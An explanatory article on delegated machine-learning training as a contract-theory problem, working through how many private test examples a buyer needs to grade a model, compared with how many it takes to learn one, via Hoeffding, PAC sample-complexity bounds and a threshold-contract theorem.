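# How large a test set makes hidden effort unimportant when model training is delegated, and how that compares with the data needed to learn

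## What does the buyer of a trained model pay for, and what can she not see?

In delegated machine learning, one party pays another to collect training data and fit a predictive model to it. Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how to pay for work one cannot watch, calls the buyer the principal (by custom "she") and the supplier the agent ("he"). The principal wants an accurate model, while the agent wants a payment that exceeds his costs, most of which come from the data. She usually cannot see how much data he collected, but she can keep some labelled examples to herself, test the finished model on them and pay him according to its score.

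How well this works depends on how many examples she keeps for testing. *Delegating Data Collection in Decentralized Machine Learning* (Ananthakrishnan, Bates and colleagues, 2024) states that a moderate test set can make the agent's hidden effort almost harmless to the principal, even when the set is far too small for her to train a good model on it herself.

*Delegated Classification* (Saig, Talgam-Cohen and Rosenfeld, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that buys a triage classifier to decide whether arriving patients should be hospitalised or treated as outpatients. The provider curates, cleans and annotates the training data. He can cut costs by annotating only some of the records, buying cheap, poor annotations, or leaving outliers in. The hospital receives the trained model but no reliable record of how he prepared the data.

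Suppose that doing the job properly takes four million labelled records at 6.25 cents each, or $250,000 in all, and produces a model that is right 90% of the time. A provider who stops at three million records saves $62,500, and under the error curve set out below, the model is still right 89.2% of the time. If he stops at one million, he saves $187,500 and accuracy drops to 85%. Under a flat fee, he has no reason to collect even that many. If the hospital tries the model on 200 patients and it gets 174 right, the hospital cannot reliably tell whether it has the 90% model or the 85% model, because a score of 87% is within 1.5 standard deviations of either model's average.

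Saig and colleagues describe the difficulty the same way. A middling score can come from an agent who worked hard but drew an uninformative training sample, or from one who hardly worked. The choice of test examples adds a second source of noise, which was larger than the first in their data. This matters because the test set is the part the principal controls.

### The order of play

The model of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues has five steps.

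1. The principal announces a contract, a rule that assigns a payment t to every test accuracy she might measure.
2. The agent reads the contract and chooses n, the number of training examples to collect. Each costs him α.
3. He trains a model on them and delivers it.
4. The principal scores the model on m private test examples.
5. She pays what the contract prescribes for that score.

If the model's true accuracy is a, the principal's utility is a − βt and the agent's is t − αn. β converts money into accuracy, so 1/β is how much a full unit of accuracy is worth to her in money. If each percentage point is worth $100,000 to the hospital, 1/β is $10 million, and a payment of $250,000 reduces the hospital's utility by 0.025, as much as losing 2.5 percentage points of accuracy would. The principal benefits from the true accuracy but can base the payment only on the measured accuracy.

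These steps rest on several assumptions. The test examples are independent draws from the same distribution as the cases on which the principal will use the model. She commits to the test set in advance, and the agent cannot access it until she has scored his model; otherwise he could fit the model to the test. Both parties care about expected utility, not risk. The agent can decline the job, so a workable contract must leave him at least as well off as doing nothing (the participation constraint). Payments cannot be negative. This rule, called limited liability, makes the principal's problem much harder than it would be if she could impose unlimited fines. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) explains that the rule reflects the different roles of the two parties and excludes trivial but unrealistic solutions.

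In this model, effort means the quantity of data. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), a paper on paying human annotators, describes work of this kind as measuring effort by the amount of data and assuming that every data point is correctly annotated. The model therefore keeps only the first of the hospital's three worries. In an appendix, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the agent choose label quality as well, at a price that rises with quality. They find that he chooses the same quality level whatever accuracy he is aiming for, and that a principal who knows his costs can work out that level. Letting him choose quality then gives him nothing more to hide. This result depends on the principal knowing the cost of good labels, which a hospital new to the market may well not know.

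Other papers set up the same trade differently. In Saig and colleagues' setup, the buyer has a fixed budget and wants the most accurate model it can buy, so money left over is worth nothing to her. *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026) also uses outsourced classifier training as an example, but gives the provider only two options, an expensive training procedure and a cheap one. Asking how much hidden effort reduces utility makes sense only in the version with a continuous choice of n and a price on accuracy.

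### The error curve

The link between effort and result is a formula. After n training examples, the expected accuracy on the test set is

1 − θ − d/n^p.

Here θ is the lowest error achievable on the task with any amount of data, and d/n^p is the excess error, which shrinks as data is added. The constant d is larger when the agent trains a more complex model, and p determines how fast the excess error shrinks. With p = 1/2, halving the excess error takes four times the data. This slow rate is why the provider who skipped a quarter of the records lost less than one percentage point of accuracy.

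Theory and measurement both support this shape, though neither shows that it holds exactly. Statistical theory gives p = 1/2 for classification in the worst case and p = 1 for the squared error of ordinary linear regression. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports that neural networks improve along power laws across many applications, but with exponents that must be measured. *LCDB 1.1* (Yan, Mohr and Viering, 2025) plots error against training-set size for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from the smooth pattern, because the error rose somewhere as data grew or the gains did not diminish steadily. The share was 1.5% for decision trees and 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network, so a buyer has good reason to ask which method her supplier uses before she trusts the formula.

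Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also treat the theoretical upper bounds on the error as equalities. They argue that if the true curve is better than the bound, the principal still gets the accuracy she contracted for but pays more than she needed to. They leave open how an agent would behave after discovering the true curve while collecting data.

### What she would order if she could see everything

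The natural benchmark is a principal who knows θ and for whom the score reveals n exactly. She would name a number of examples and pay the agent his cost, αn, and no more. Her utility would then be

1 − θ − d/n^p − αβn.

The derivative with respect to n is pd/n^(p+1) − αβ. It is zero where one more example adds exactly as much accuracy as it costs, which gives the first-best sample size

n* = (pd/αβ)^(1/(p+1)).

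The objective is concave, since its second derivative is −p(p+1)d/n^(p+2), so n* is a maximum, as required. The word "convex" in the published proof is an error. With p = 1/2, n* is proportional to the price of data raised to the power −2/3. If labels become eight times as expensive, the principal orders a quarter as many and accepts twice the excess error.

A useful identity follows. Write e* for the excess error at the optimum, d/n*^p. Multiplying the condition pd/n*^(p+1) = αβ through by n* gives

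αβn* = p·e*.

The left side is the whole data bill in units of accuracy. At p = 1/2 it is always half of the excess error that remains, whatever the prices. Substituting it into the principal's utility gives the first-best utility,

1 − θ − (1 + p)e*,

which agrees with the longer expression in the paper's appendix. It is the yardstick for everything a contract achieves under worse information.

The contract that achieves this outcome is a threshold contract, which pays αn* if test accuracy reaches 1 − θ − e* and nothing otherwise. For the hospital, this means paying $250,000 for a score of 90% or better. When the score is exact, an agent who stops one record short earns nothing, and one who collects extra records pays for them himself. The agent makes zero profit, so he is indifferent between doing the job and refusing it. Dütting and colleagues follow the usual convention that he then does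 what the principal prefers, because a very small change to the contract would make him strictly prefer that choice.

### Hidden action and hidden state

Unlike the principal in this benchmark, a real principal faces two kinds of ignorance. *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) calls them hidden action and hidden information, for which economists had borrowed the insurance terms moral hazard and adverse selection. The hidden action here is the agent's choice of n, the number of training records. Arrow observed that a hidden action is a problem only if it does not completely determine the outcome, because otherwise the principal could infer the action from the outcome. The hospital could infer n if it knew that θ was 0.05 and could measure accuracy perfectly. A model that is right 90% of the time would then have an excess error of 0.05, and n must be four million to produce that. With a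 finite test set, the hospital can only estimate accuracy, so an agent who uses fewer records may go undetected.

Scoring one model cannot reveal the hidden state θ, however large the test set is. If the hospital measures an accuracy of exactly 87%, θ could be 0.08 and the excess error 0.05, which means the provider collected his four million records. But θ could also be 0.05 and the excess error 0.08, which means he collected about 1.56 million. In the second case, he can report the accuracy truthfully and still falsely claim that the task was hard. Contracts for a buyer who does not know θ need separate treatment, and until then we assume that she knows it.

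### Two meanings of d, and a running example

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use the letter d for two quantities, and confusing them makes the numbers wrong by large factors. The first is the constant on the error curve. The second is the VC dimension, written D here, which is a standard measure of how complex a class of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines in a plane. The classical bound for classification puts the excess error after n examples at C√(D/n), where C is a constant. Matching this to d/n^p with p = 1/2 gives d = C√D. But d is D itself in the paper's estimate that learning an ε-optimal model, one whose error is within ε of the best in its class, takes on the order of d/ε² examples.

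If D = 10,000 and C = 1, then d = 100. An excess error of 0.05 then requires D/0.05², or four million examples. This matches the error curve, since 100/√4,000,000 = 0.05. Putting 100 into "d/ε²" by mistake would give 40,000 examples, a hundred times too few, and putting 10,000 into the error curve would give forty billion.

Setting C to 1 is a convenience. Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*, showed that the best possible guarantee on excess error is of the order of √(θD/n) + D/n, apart from a term for the required confidence. This confirms that the excess error grows with the square root of D when θ is not small, and shows that learning takes fewer examples as θ approaches zero. With all constants at 1 and θ = 0.05, their expression reaches an excess error of 0.05 at roughly 520,000 examples, about an eighth of the four million given by the simpler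 curve. Since the constant in their theorem is 200 million, neither figure should be read as a forecast. The simpler curve is adequate for comparing the size of a test set with the size of a training set, but it may overstate the number of examples needed to learn when the achievable error is low.

The hospital's figures come from the following parameters, which serve as the running example from here on.

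| Quantity | Symbol | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest achievable error | θ | 0.05 |
| Rate of improvement | p | 1/2 |
| VC dimension | D | 10,000 |
| Constant on the error curve, √D | d | 100 |
| Excess error at the first-best sample size | e* | 0.05 |
| First-best sample size | n* | 4,000,000 |
| Cost of the data, in units of accuracy | αβn* | 0.025 |
| First-best utility | 1 − θ − (1 + p)e* | 0.875 |

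The example fixes only the product αβ, at 6.25 × 10⁻⁹, so other dollar amounts are possible. If the principal valued accuracy twice as highly and labels cost twice as much, she would place the same order.

A hospital with these parameters would like a model trained on four million records and a utility of 0.875. It cannot check how many records were used, but it can choose m, the number of its own patients on whom it tests the model. Those patients have to come from past files or from the first weeks of use. How large must m be?

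## Why does it take fewer examples to grade a model than to learn one?

To grade a finished model, the hospital has to estimate one number, the share of patients the model classifies correctly. To learn a model, it has to work out the right decision for every kind of patient, which may mean answering thousands of separate questions from the same data. Standard results in statistics give the number of examples needed for each task.

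### The cost of grading

Suppose the delivered model has true accuracy a. The hospital runs it on m of its own patients and writes down 1 for each correct classification and 0 for each mistake. If the patients are independent draws from the population the hospital serves, the list is a record of m tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability a. The measured accuracy â is the share of heads. Hoeffding's inequality limits how often it can stray from a:

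P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2·exp(−2mε²).

The proof starts with Markov's inequality. For any λ > 0, the probability that the number of heads exceeds its mean by at least mε is at most e^(−λmε) times the expected value of e^(λ(heads − mean)). Because the tosses are independent, this expected value is a product of m factors, each at most e^(λ²/8) since a toss adds between 0 and 1 to the count. This makes the bound exp(mλ²/8 − λmε), which is smallest at λ = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2mε²). The factor of 2 in front covers errors in both directions.

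If the hospital accepts a probability δ of a misleading score, it sets the right-hand side equal to δ and solves for m:

m ≥ ln(2/δ)/(2ε²).

For ε = δ = 0.05 this gives 738 patients. Increasing the confidence by reducing δ to one in a thousand raises the number only to 1,521, while doubling the precision by halving ε quadruples it from 738 to 2,952. With 200 patients, the inequality guarantees a margin of only 9.6 percentage points at 95% confidence.

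This derivation does not depend on the size of the model. It represents both a decision tree with ten branches and a neural network with ten billion parameters as lists of ones and zeros.

The result depends on the earlier condition that the agent finishes the model without seeing the test set. If he had obtained the 738 records, he could deliver a lookup table that returns the right answer for those patients and a random guess for everyone else. It would score 100% on the test with a true accuracy of about 50%. Hoeffding's inequality would not apply, because the results would no longer be tosses of a coin with bias a. The condition also fails if the hospital uses the scores to adjust the model and then retests it on the same patients.

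In general, no other grading method can get by with many fewer examples. Suppose one model is right 55% of the time and another 45%. Any method that measures accuracy to within less than five points can tell them apart. After m patients, the expected numbers of correct answers differ by 0.1m, while each number fluctuates by about √m/2. The difference is clearly larger than the fluctuations only when m reaches the hundreds. By the same comparison, for accuracies of ½ + ε and ½ − ε, m must be of the order of 1/ε².

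Arunachalam and de Wolf (2016), in *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms*, prove a bound of this kind using the overlap between two probability distributions, which is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they share no possible outcomes. For m tosses of these two coins, the overlap is (1 − 4ε²)^(m/2). A method can keep its probability of error to at most δ, whichever coin it faces, only if the overlap is at most 2√(δ(1 − δ)). With ε = δ = 0.05, that takes at least 166 tosses. If the hospital knows nothing about the model in advance, the number of patients it needs therefore lies between 166 and 738.

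### Choosing among many candidates

Now suppose there is no provider, and the hospital chooses among K candidate models by scoring them all on the same n records. The probability that any one score is wrong by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²). But with a thousand candidates and few records, some mediocre model will probably score well by chance, and the hospital will pick it.

The union bound deals with this. The probability that at least one score is misleading is no larger than the sum of the separate probabilities, 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ gives

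n ≥ ln(2K/δ)/(2ε²).

At ε = δ = 0.05, grading a thousand candidates takes 2,120 records and grading a million takes 3,501. Making sure that the chosen model is ε-optimal takes four times as many, because the winner's score may be too high and the best model's score too low, so every score must be right to within ε/2. The number of records still grows only with the logarithm of K, so searching through a million models is practical.

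But most useful classes, such as the straight lines in a plane, contain infinitely many models. Many of these models label the available records identically, so we can count the different ways the class can label n records instead of counting its models. By Sauer's lemma, a class of VC dimension D can label n records in at most (en/D)^D ways when n is at least D. Straight lines in a plane have D = 3, so they can label a thousand points in at most about 744 million of the 2^1000 conceivable ways.

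Replacing K with (en/D)^D turns ln K into D·ln(en/D). The logarithm meant that a long list of candidates required few extra records, but here it brings the exponent D down as a factor. The number of records needed to learn is therefore proportional to D, apart from a slowly growing term. With D = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, the substitution gives about 80 million records.

This substitution is a heuristic, because the union bound assumes a list fixed in advance and the list of labellings depends on the records. The usual proof solves this problem by imagining a second sample of the same size. A model whose score on the real sample is far from its true accuracy will probably score differently on the two samples. Together the samples contain 2n records, which the class can label in a limited number of ways. Once the pooled records are known, the list of labellings is fixed and the only randomness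 left is in how the records are split between the two samples, so the union bound applies.

The extra logarithm is a product of crude counting. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026) credits its removal chiefly to Talagrand's work of 1994, which used chaining, a technique that handles similar models together instead of counting each one separately. The resulting rate, as Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, states it, is of the order of

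(D + ln(1/δ))/ε².

This many examples suffice to find an ε-optimal model with probability 1 − δ, whatever the data look like. "Agnostic" means that no model in the class has to be perfect. The simplest procedure, picking the model with the fewest errors on the training data, achieves this rate.

Up to a constant, the ln(1/δ)/ε² term in this expression is the number of examples needed to measure one model's accuracy, and the D/ε² term is the number of additional examples needed to choose the model. At δ = 0.05, ln(1/δ) is about 3, while D in the running example is 10,000.

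### Ten thousand coins

The rate above comes from an upper bound, which doesn't rule out an algorithm that learns from far less data. Arunachalam and de Wolf give a short proof that no algorithm can do this on every task.

Suppose the hospital's patients fall into 10,000 equally common types, and the class of models includes every possible way of assigning "admit" or "send home" to those types. A VC dimension of 10,000 guarantees that such a set of types exists. For each type, one of the two decisions is right with probability ½ + 2ε, which is 60% when ε = 0.05, but the learner doesn't know which one, so each type is like a slightly biased coin. The best model picks the better decision for every type, and each wrong pick adds 4ε/10,000 to a model's error. An ε-optimal model can therefore be wrong about at most a quarter of the types.

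The proof counts information.

1. To get three quarters of the types right with 95% confidence, the learner must obtain at least about 1,790 bits of information about the 10,000 biases. In general, the amount is proportional to D.
2. A set of n independent examples carries at most n times as much information as one example.
3. One example is a single toss of one 60/40 coin, which carries about 0.029 bits. For small ε the amount is close to 11.5ε².

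Dividing 1,790 by 0.029 gives a minimum of about 62,000 examples, and in general the minimum is of the order of D/ε². Arunachalam and de Wolf found that giving the learner examples in the form of quantum states reduces this number by at most a constant factor.

The argument for learning uses D coins, one for each type of patient, whereas the argument for grading used one coin. The learner needs patients of every type, because a patient of one type gives no information about any other. A grader with 738 patients has data on at most 738 of the 10,000 types, so more than nine tenths of them are missing. It can still estimate the model's average accuracy, because the types in its data are a random selection.

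The constants are uncertain, and they matter to a buyer. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2016), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, derived the sharpest possible lower bound of this kind. On the least favourable data, the average excess error of any learning algorithm is at least about 0.17·√(D/n) when n is much larger than D. For D = 10,000 and an excess error of 0.05, learning therefore takes at least about 116,000 examples. They also found a miscalculation in a textbook's proof of a similar bound. Correcting it lowers the minimum implied by that bound in this case from 32 million examples to about 7,800.

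The running example's figure for learning, 4,000,000 examples, is about 5,400 times the 738 needed for grading. Even the lower bound for learning, 116,000, is more than 150 times the grading figure.

### When errors are rare

Accuracies near one half are the hardest to measure. A single test result has variance a(1 − a), which is 0.25 for a coin-flipping model but 0.09 for one that is right 90% of the time. Hoeffding's inequality ignores this difference. Bernstein's inequality takes the variance v into account and gives

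m ≥ ln(2/δ)·(2v + 2ε/3)/ε².

For a model with 90% accuracy and ε = δ = 0.05, this requires 315 patients instead of 738, and the usual normal approximation gives about 140. The hospital does not know v in advance, so it must plan with a cautious guess. After the test, it can compute an exact binomial interval, the range of accuracies under which the observed count would not be surprising. For the earlier score of 174 out of 200, this interval runs from about 81.5% to 91%, narrower than Hoeffding's range of 77% to 97%.

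The saving is larger when errors are very rare. For handwriting recognition, *What size test set gives good error rate estimates?* (Guyon, Makhoul and colleagues, 1998) recommends at least 10,000 independent test characters when the error rate is around 1%. A test of that size contains about 100 errors and measures the error rate to within roughly 0.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 461,000 characters for the same margin. A fixed ε can also mislead, because a margin of five percentage points is useless for comparing recognisers with error rates around 1%.

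Learning also takes fewer examples when error rates are low. If some model in the class makes no errors, the number needed drops to the order of (D + ln(1/δ))/ε. Arunachalam and de Wolf's proof for this case gives one common type of patient a probability of 1 − 4ε and spreads the remaining 4ε evenly over D rare types. Because the labels contain no noise, one example of a rare type is enough to determine the right decision for it. But at ε = 0.05 only one patient in five belongs to a rare type, so an example carries 0.2 bits on average. With constants set to 1, D/ε is 200,000 for the running example. Picking any model with no training errors is no longer the best procedure. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, it can require more examples by a factor of log(1/ε). Hanneke showed in 2016 how to avoid this extra factor.

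A model that is wrong more than 5% of the time has at most a 0.95^m chance of passing m test cases without a mistake, so each added case multiplies that bound by the same factor, 0.95. After 59 cases without a mistake, the hospital can be 95% confident that the model's error rate is no higher than 5%.

Most real tasks lie between these extremes. For learning, solving the bound of Mathiasen and colleagues for n gives on the order of D·(θ/ε² + 1/ε) examples, leaving out the confidence term. For grading, an ε-optimal model has an error rate of at most θ + ε, so the variance of one test result is also at most θ + ε. Bernstein's inequality then gives on the order of ln(1/δ)·(θ/ε² + 1/ε) examples. The expression in brackets is the same in both, so both numbers fall in the same proportion as θ falls, and learning still takes about D/ln(1/δ) times as many examples as grading.

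The hospital also needs fewer test patients if it compares two models on the same people. Suppose it already has a triage rule that is right 85% of the time, and the new model is right 90% of the time. They disagree on 7% of patients: the new model is right on 6% and the old rule on 1%. Only these disagreements affect the difference in score, which has a variance of 0.0675 per patient. If the hospital tested the two on separate groups, the variances would add up to 0.2175. To estimate the difference to within five points with 95% confidence, it needs about 104 patients if it tests both on the same people, or about 335 per group if it tests them on separate groups.

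Pairing works best when the two models are nearly alike. If the share of patients on whom they disagree shrinks in proportion to ε, the number of patients needed for a paired test grows like 1/ε instead of 1/ε². But a paired test measures only the difference between the two models, so the hospital first needs a useful reference model.

### How the rate of learning changes the comparison

The bounds for classification correspond to p = 1/2 on the error curve. For other values of p, reducing the excess error to ε takes

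n = (d/ε)^(1/p)

training examples, while grading to within ε still takes about 1/ε². The test set in the theorem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues follows the same 1/ε², with log(d/ε) in place of the term for confidence. Dividing the cost of learning by that of grading gives d^(1/p)·ε^(2 − 1/p). At p = 1/2 the power of ε is zero, and the ratio is d², or D, at every level of precision. For smaller p the power is negative, so the ratio grows as the buyer asks for more precision. For larger p it shrinks.

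The table shows how quickly these cases diverge. Every row for learning uses the value of d for which reaching ε = 0.05 takes four million examples, as in the running example.

| Task | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.0125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, p = 1 | 4 million | 8 million | 16 million |
| Learning, p = 1/2 | 4 million | 16 million | 64 million |
| Learning, p = 0.18 | 4 million | 188 million | 8.8 billion |
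| Grading, δ = 0.05 | 738 | 2,952 | 11,805 |

When p = 1, learning can take fewer examples than grading. Learning then takes d/ε examples and grading takes 1/ε², so learning takes fewer once ε is below 1/d. With Hoeffding's constant and δ = 0.05, that threshold becomes about 1.8/d. If d = 100 and ε = 0.01, learning takes 10,000 examples and grading takes 18,445.

In ordinary linear regression, the standard example, coefficients estimated from n training examples are off by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The excess squared error depends on the square of that amount, so it falls like 1/n. But the test score also includes noise in the outcomes that no model can predict, and over m test examples this noise averages out only at the rate 1/√m. A buyer of a simple regression model may therefore need more data to verify the last small improvement than was used to produce it.

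The order reverses only when learning is fast and scores are noisy. Classification without noise also has p = 1, but it keeps the usual order because a score close to 100% hardly fluctuates, so grading takes only about 1/ε examples.

### What to use in place of a parameter count

For linear classifiers with a constant term, D is the number of input features plus one, which is also the number of parameters. For neural networks, using the parameter count as D can overstate how many examples are needed to learn from real data. For a network with a billion parameters, D/ε² at ε = 0.05 would be 400 billion examples. The theorems behind this number cover every possible distribution of data, including one in which 10,000 types of patient have nothing in common. In real data, similar patients usually need similar decisions, and a network can use this to learn from fewer examples.

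Experiments also show that a larger network does not necessarily need more data. *Neural Scaling Laws for Deep Regression* (2025) reports clear power laws, up to about 29,000 examples, for networks trained to predict physical parameters. The exponents were smallest for networks with only one or two layers and tended to rise with network size, so larger networks tended to make better use of additional data.

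The exponent of a learning curve, which measures how quickly error falls as training data grows, seems to depend more on the data than on the method. *On Data Scaling in Tabular ML* (2026) fitted power laws to 71 learning curves from nine methods on eight large datasets. The fits allowed each method its own starting level and lowest achievable error. When all methods on a dataset shared one exponent instead of each having its own, the share of variance explained fell by less than 0.01 on seven of the eight datasets. A buyer could learn something about her task's exponent from a cheap method before ordering an expensive one, at least for data of this kind.

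The measured exponents are mostly well below 1/2. In that study they were about 0.16 for predicting cooking times and 0.18 for both weather and map routing. At these rates, halving the excess error takes between 43 and 71 times as much data, compared with four times as much at an exponent of 1/2. For estimating delivery times the exponent was 0.0055. If that rate held, halving the excess error would require multiplying the data by a 55-digit number, which probably just means that more data barely helped in the range studied. *Scaling Remote Sensing Foundation Models* (2025) found an exponent of 0.03 when pretraining on 5,000 to a million images, after excluding runs that had got stuck.

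The tabular study measured root-mean-square error or average precision, and the remote-sensing study measured pretraining loss, so neither directly gives a value of p for classification accuracy. The exponents are also hard to estimate. *Scaling Laws for Classical Machine Learning on Tabular Data* (2026) produced 1,648 fits from 11,536 training runs, and each fit estimated three quantities from seven points. All the fits converged, but over a limited range a small exponent with a low error floor can look much like a larger exponent with a higher floor. Those two curves have very different implications for a buyer who wants to know how much more data would help.

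There are also theoretical reasons to expect small exponents. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) considers a learner who masters each situation by encountering it. If K situations are equally common, the share still unmastered after n examples falls exponentially, as e^(−n/K). If their frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, in which the k-th most common situation has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), the share falls as a power law with exponent β/(1 + β). This is because after n examples, the learner has typically encountered the situations with probability above 1/n, which are roughly the n^(1/(1+β)) most common. The rest have a combined probability proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)). An exponent of 0.18 corresponds to β = 0.22, a distribution with a very long tail of rare cases.

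For language models, *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) likewise predicts the exponent from statistics of the text, which are measured separately from any training run. It then compares the prediction with the learning curves of real models.

A long tail of rare conditions slows learning because the training data must include each condition before the model can handle it. It does not slow grading in the same way. If rare conditions together make up a tenth of the hospital's patients, about 74 of its 738 test patients will have one, and the score will reflect how the model does on such patients as a group. Most of the rare conditions will not appear in those 738 records, so the hospital could not use the records to teach a model about them.

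## How large must the test set be before hidden effort stops mattering?

With 738 test patients, the hospital can measure a finished model's accuracy to within five percentage points. But the provider knows how imprecise the test is and accounts for that when deciding how many records to collect. So the number of test patients the hospital needs depends on how he responds to the test and how much utility the hospital is willing to lose.

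### What the definition requires

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues call hidden action insignificant at level ε if the first-best contract, used with a finite test set, gives the principal an expected utility of at least OPT − ε for every value of θ. Here OPT is the optimal expected utility of contracting, and θ is the lowest achievable error. The hospital's first-best contract pays $250,000 for a score of 90% or better. When hidden action is insignificant, the hospital can use this contract without moving the bar or raising the payment to account for test noise, and lose at most ε in expected utility. It still has to know θ to set the bar.

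The definition does not fully settle what OPT means. Its wording suggests the best utility that any contract could achieve with the same finite test set, but then a tiny test set can qualify because it also lowers the benchmark. Suppose the hospital tests the model on a single patient and pays $250,000 if the model gets that patient right. The provider would then collect about 342,000 records, which gives the hospital a utility of 0.760. The best contract for a one-patient test pays about $520,000 for a correct answer and gives the hospital 0.774. Hidden action would therefore count as insignificant at level 0.015, although the hospital gets 0.115 less than its first-best utility of 0.875.

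OPT makes more sense as the first-best utility. No contract can exceed it, because the agent refuses any job whose expected payment is below his costs. A guarantee measured against the first-best utility therefore also holds under the weaker reading.

The level ε is an amount of utility here, whereas in Hoeffding's inequality it was the distance between measured and true accuracy. If a hospital values each percentage point of accuracy at $100,000, a level of 0.01 means that it loses at most the equivalent of $100,000 because effort is hidden. An error in measurement need not cause any such loss. Suppose the provider collects all four million records and his model, which is 90% accurate, scores only 87% on an unlucky draw of patients. The measurement is off by three points, but the hospital still gets a model that is 90% accurate.

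Suppose he stops at three million records and passes the test by luck. The hospital pays $250,000 for a model that is right 89.2% of the time, and its utility is 0.0077 below the first-best. If the hospital had paid him only for the three million records, the loss would have been 0.0015, because the saving on data would nearly make up for the lower accuracy. Most of the 0.0077 loss is therefore money paid for records he never collected.

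A guarantee at level ε can still allow the provider to leave out many records, because the error curve is flat near n*. Training a model to an accuracy 0.01 below the target takes 2.78 million records instead of four million, and training it to 0.001 below takes 3.84 million. Hidden action can therefore be insignificant at level 0.01 even when the provider leaves out about 30% of the records.

### The theorem and its proof

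The theorem gives a sufficient size for the test set: on the order of

(1/ε²)·log(d/ε)

examples make hidden action insignificant at level ε. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues state it as Theorem 2 in their preprint. In the conference version it is Proposition 5, in an appendix, and "Theorem 2" there is a result about repeated contracts. In the proof, d is the constant on the error curve, which is 100 for the hospital.

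The target error, ℓ* = θ + e*, is 0.10 for the hospital. The contract pays αn* if the test error is at most ℓ* and nothing otherwise. The goal is to prove that the agent will never choose a sample size whose expected error is more than ε above ℓ*.

This would be enough to limit the principal's loss, although the published proof does not explain why. She never pays more than αn*, so if the expected error is at most ℓ* + ε, her utility is at least 1 − ℓ* − ε − αβn*, which is the first-best utility minus ε. For the hospital at ε = 0.01, the accuracy would be at least 0.89 and the payment would reduce her utility by at most 0.025, leaving at least 0.865.

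To show that falling short doesn't pay, the proof compares two plans. An agent who falls short by Δ collects n₁ examples and trains a model with expected error ℓ* + Δ. An agent who overshoots by Δ collects n₂ examples and gets an expected error of ℓ* − Δ. The error curve gives

n₁ = n*·(e*/(e* + Δ))^(1/p) and n₂ = n*·(e*/(e* − Δ))^(1/p).

These expressions follow directly from the curve and differ from the ones printed in the proof. For the hospital with Δ = 0.01, n₁ is about 2.78 million and n₂ is 6.25 million.

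The next step is to work out what each plan earns. An agent who falls short by Δ gets paid only if the test understates his model's error by at least Δ. When Δ is larger than ε, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this to 2·exp(−2mε²), so his expected payment is at most that fraction of αn*. An agent who overshoots by Δ misses the payment only if the test overstates his error by more than Δ, which is just as unlikely. His expected payment is at least αn*·(1 − 2·exp(−2mε²)). Switching from falling short to overshooting therefore raises the expected payment by at least

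αn*·(1 − 4·exp(−2mε²)).

The switch also costs him α(n₂ − n₁) in extra data. Let κ be this extra cost as a share of αn*, so that κ = (n₂ − n₁)/n*. The gain covers the cost if

1 − 4·exp(−2mε²) ≥ κ.

Solving for m gives, as long as κ is below 1,

m ≥ (1/(2ε²))·ln(4/(1 − κ)).

The price of data cancels out because the payment is itself n* times that price.

In the hospital example, with ε and Δ both equal to 0.01, overshooting requires 3.47 million more records than falling short. The extra records cost about $217,000, or 87% of the $250,000 payment, so κ is 0.868 and the formula requires about 17,060 test patients. With a test of that size, a model that falls short passes at most 6.6% of the time, and one that overshoots passes at least 93.4% of the time. The higher chance of passing is worth about $217,000 to the provider, just enough to pay for the extra records. At these prices, though,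 he loses money under either plan, and the proof does not address whether he would rather refuse the job.

### Where the logarithm comes from

The formula for m depends on 1 − κ, the share of the payment that the extra data does not use up. The test's error probabilities have to fit inside this margin. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note, without a derivation, that 1/(1 − κ) is polynomial in d and 1/ε. On that basis the margin could be as narrow as (ε/d)^k for some fixed power k, and then

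ln(4/(1 − κ)) = ln 4 + k·ln(d/ε).

The power k has become a constant factor, so the required test set size is on the order of log(d/ε)/ε². The 1/ε² comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

The required test set grows slowly as the margin narrows, because the probability of a misleading score falls exponentially with the number of test examples. To make the margin ten times narrower, the principal has to add ln(10)/(2ε²) test examples, however narrow the margin already is. This is 461 examples at ε = 0.05 and 11,513 at ε = 0.01.

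A weaker bound on the test's errors would require a much larger test set. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance of the score, limits the probability of a misleading score to 1/(4mε²). If the margin is ε/d, which is 0.0005 for ε = 0.05 and d = 100, the same argument requires 400,000 test patients with Chebyshev's inequality and about 1,800 with Hoeffding's. The Chebyshev figure is d/(2ε³), so it grows in proportion to d. The logarithmic growth in d under Hoeffding's inequality thus depends on the test examples being independent, which makes large errors in the score so rare.

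The same exponential effect appears in the size of the payment when the agent has only two effort levels. Saig and colleagues proved that the smallest maximum payment that makes him choose the more expensive level is

(difference in cost)/(total variation distance between the two distributions of scores).

The total variation distance is 0 if the two levels produce the same distribution of scores and 1 if their scores never overlap. Suppose the hospital's provider can collect only one million or four million records. Choosing four million costs $187,500 more and raises the model's accuracy from 85% to 90%. With 200 test patients, the distance is about 0.72, so the hospital must offer about $261,000, 39% more than the difference in cost. With 738 patients the excess is about 4%, and with 2,000 it is less than 0.1%.

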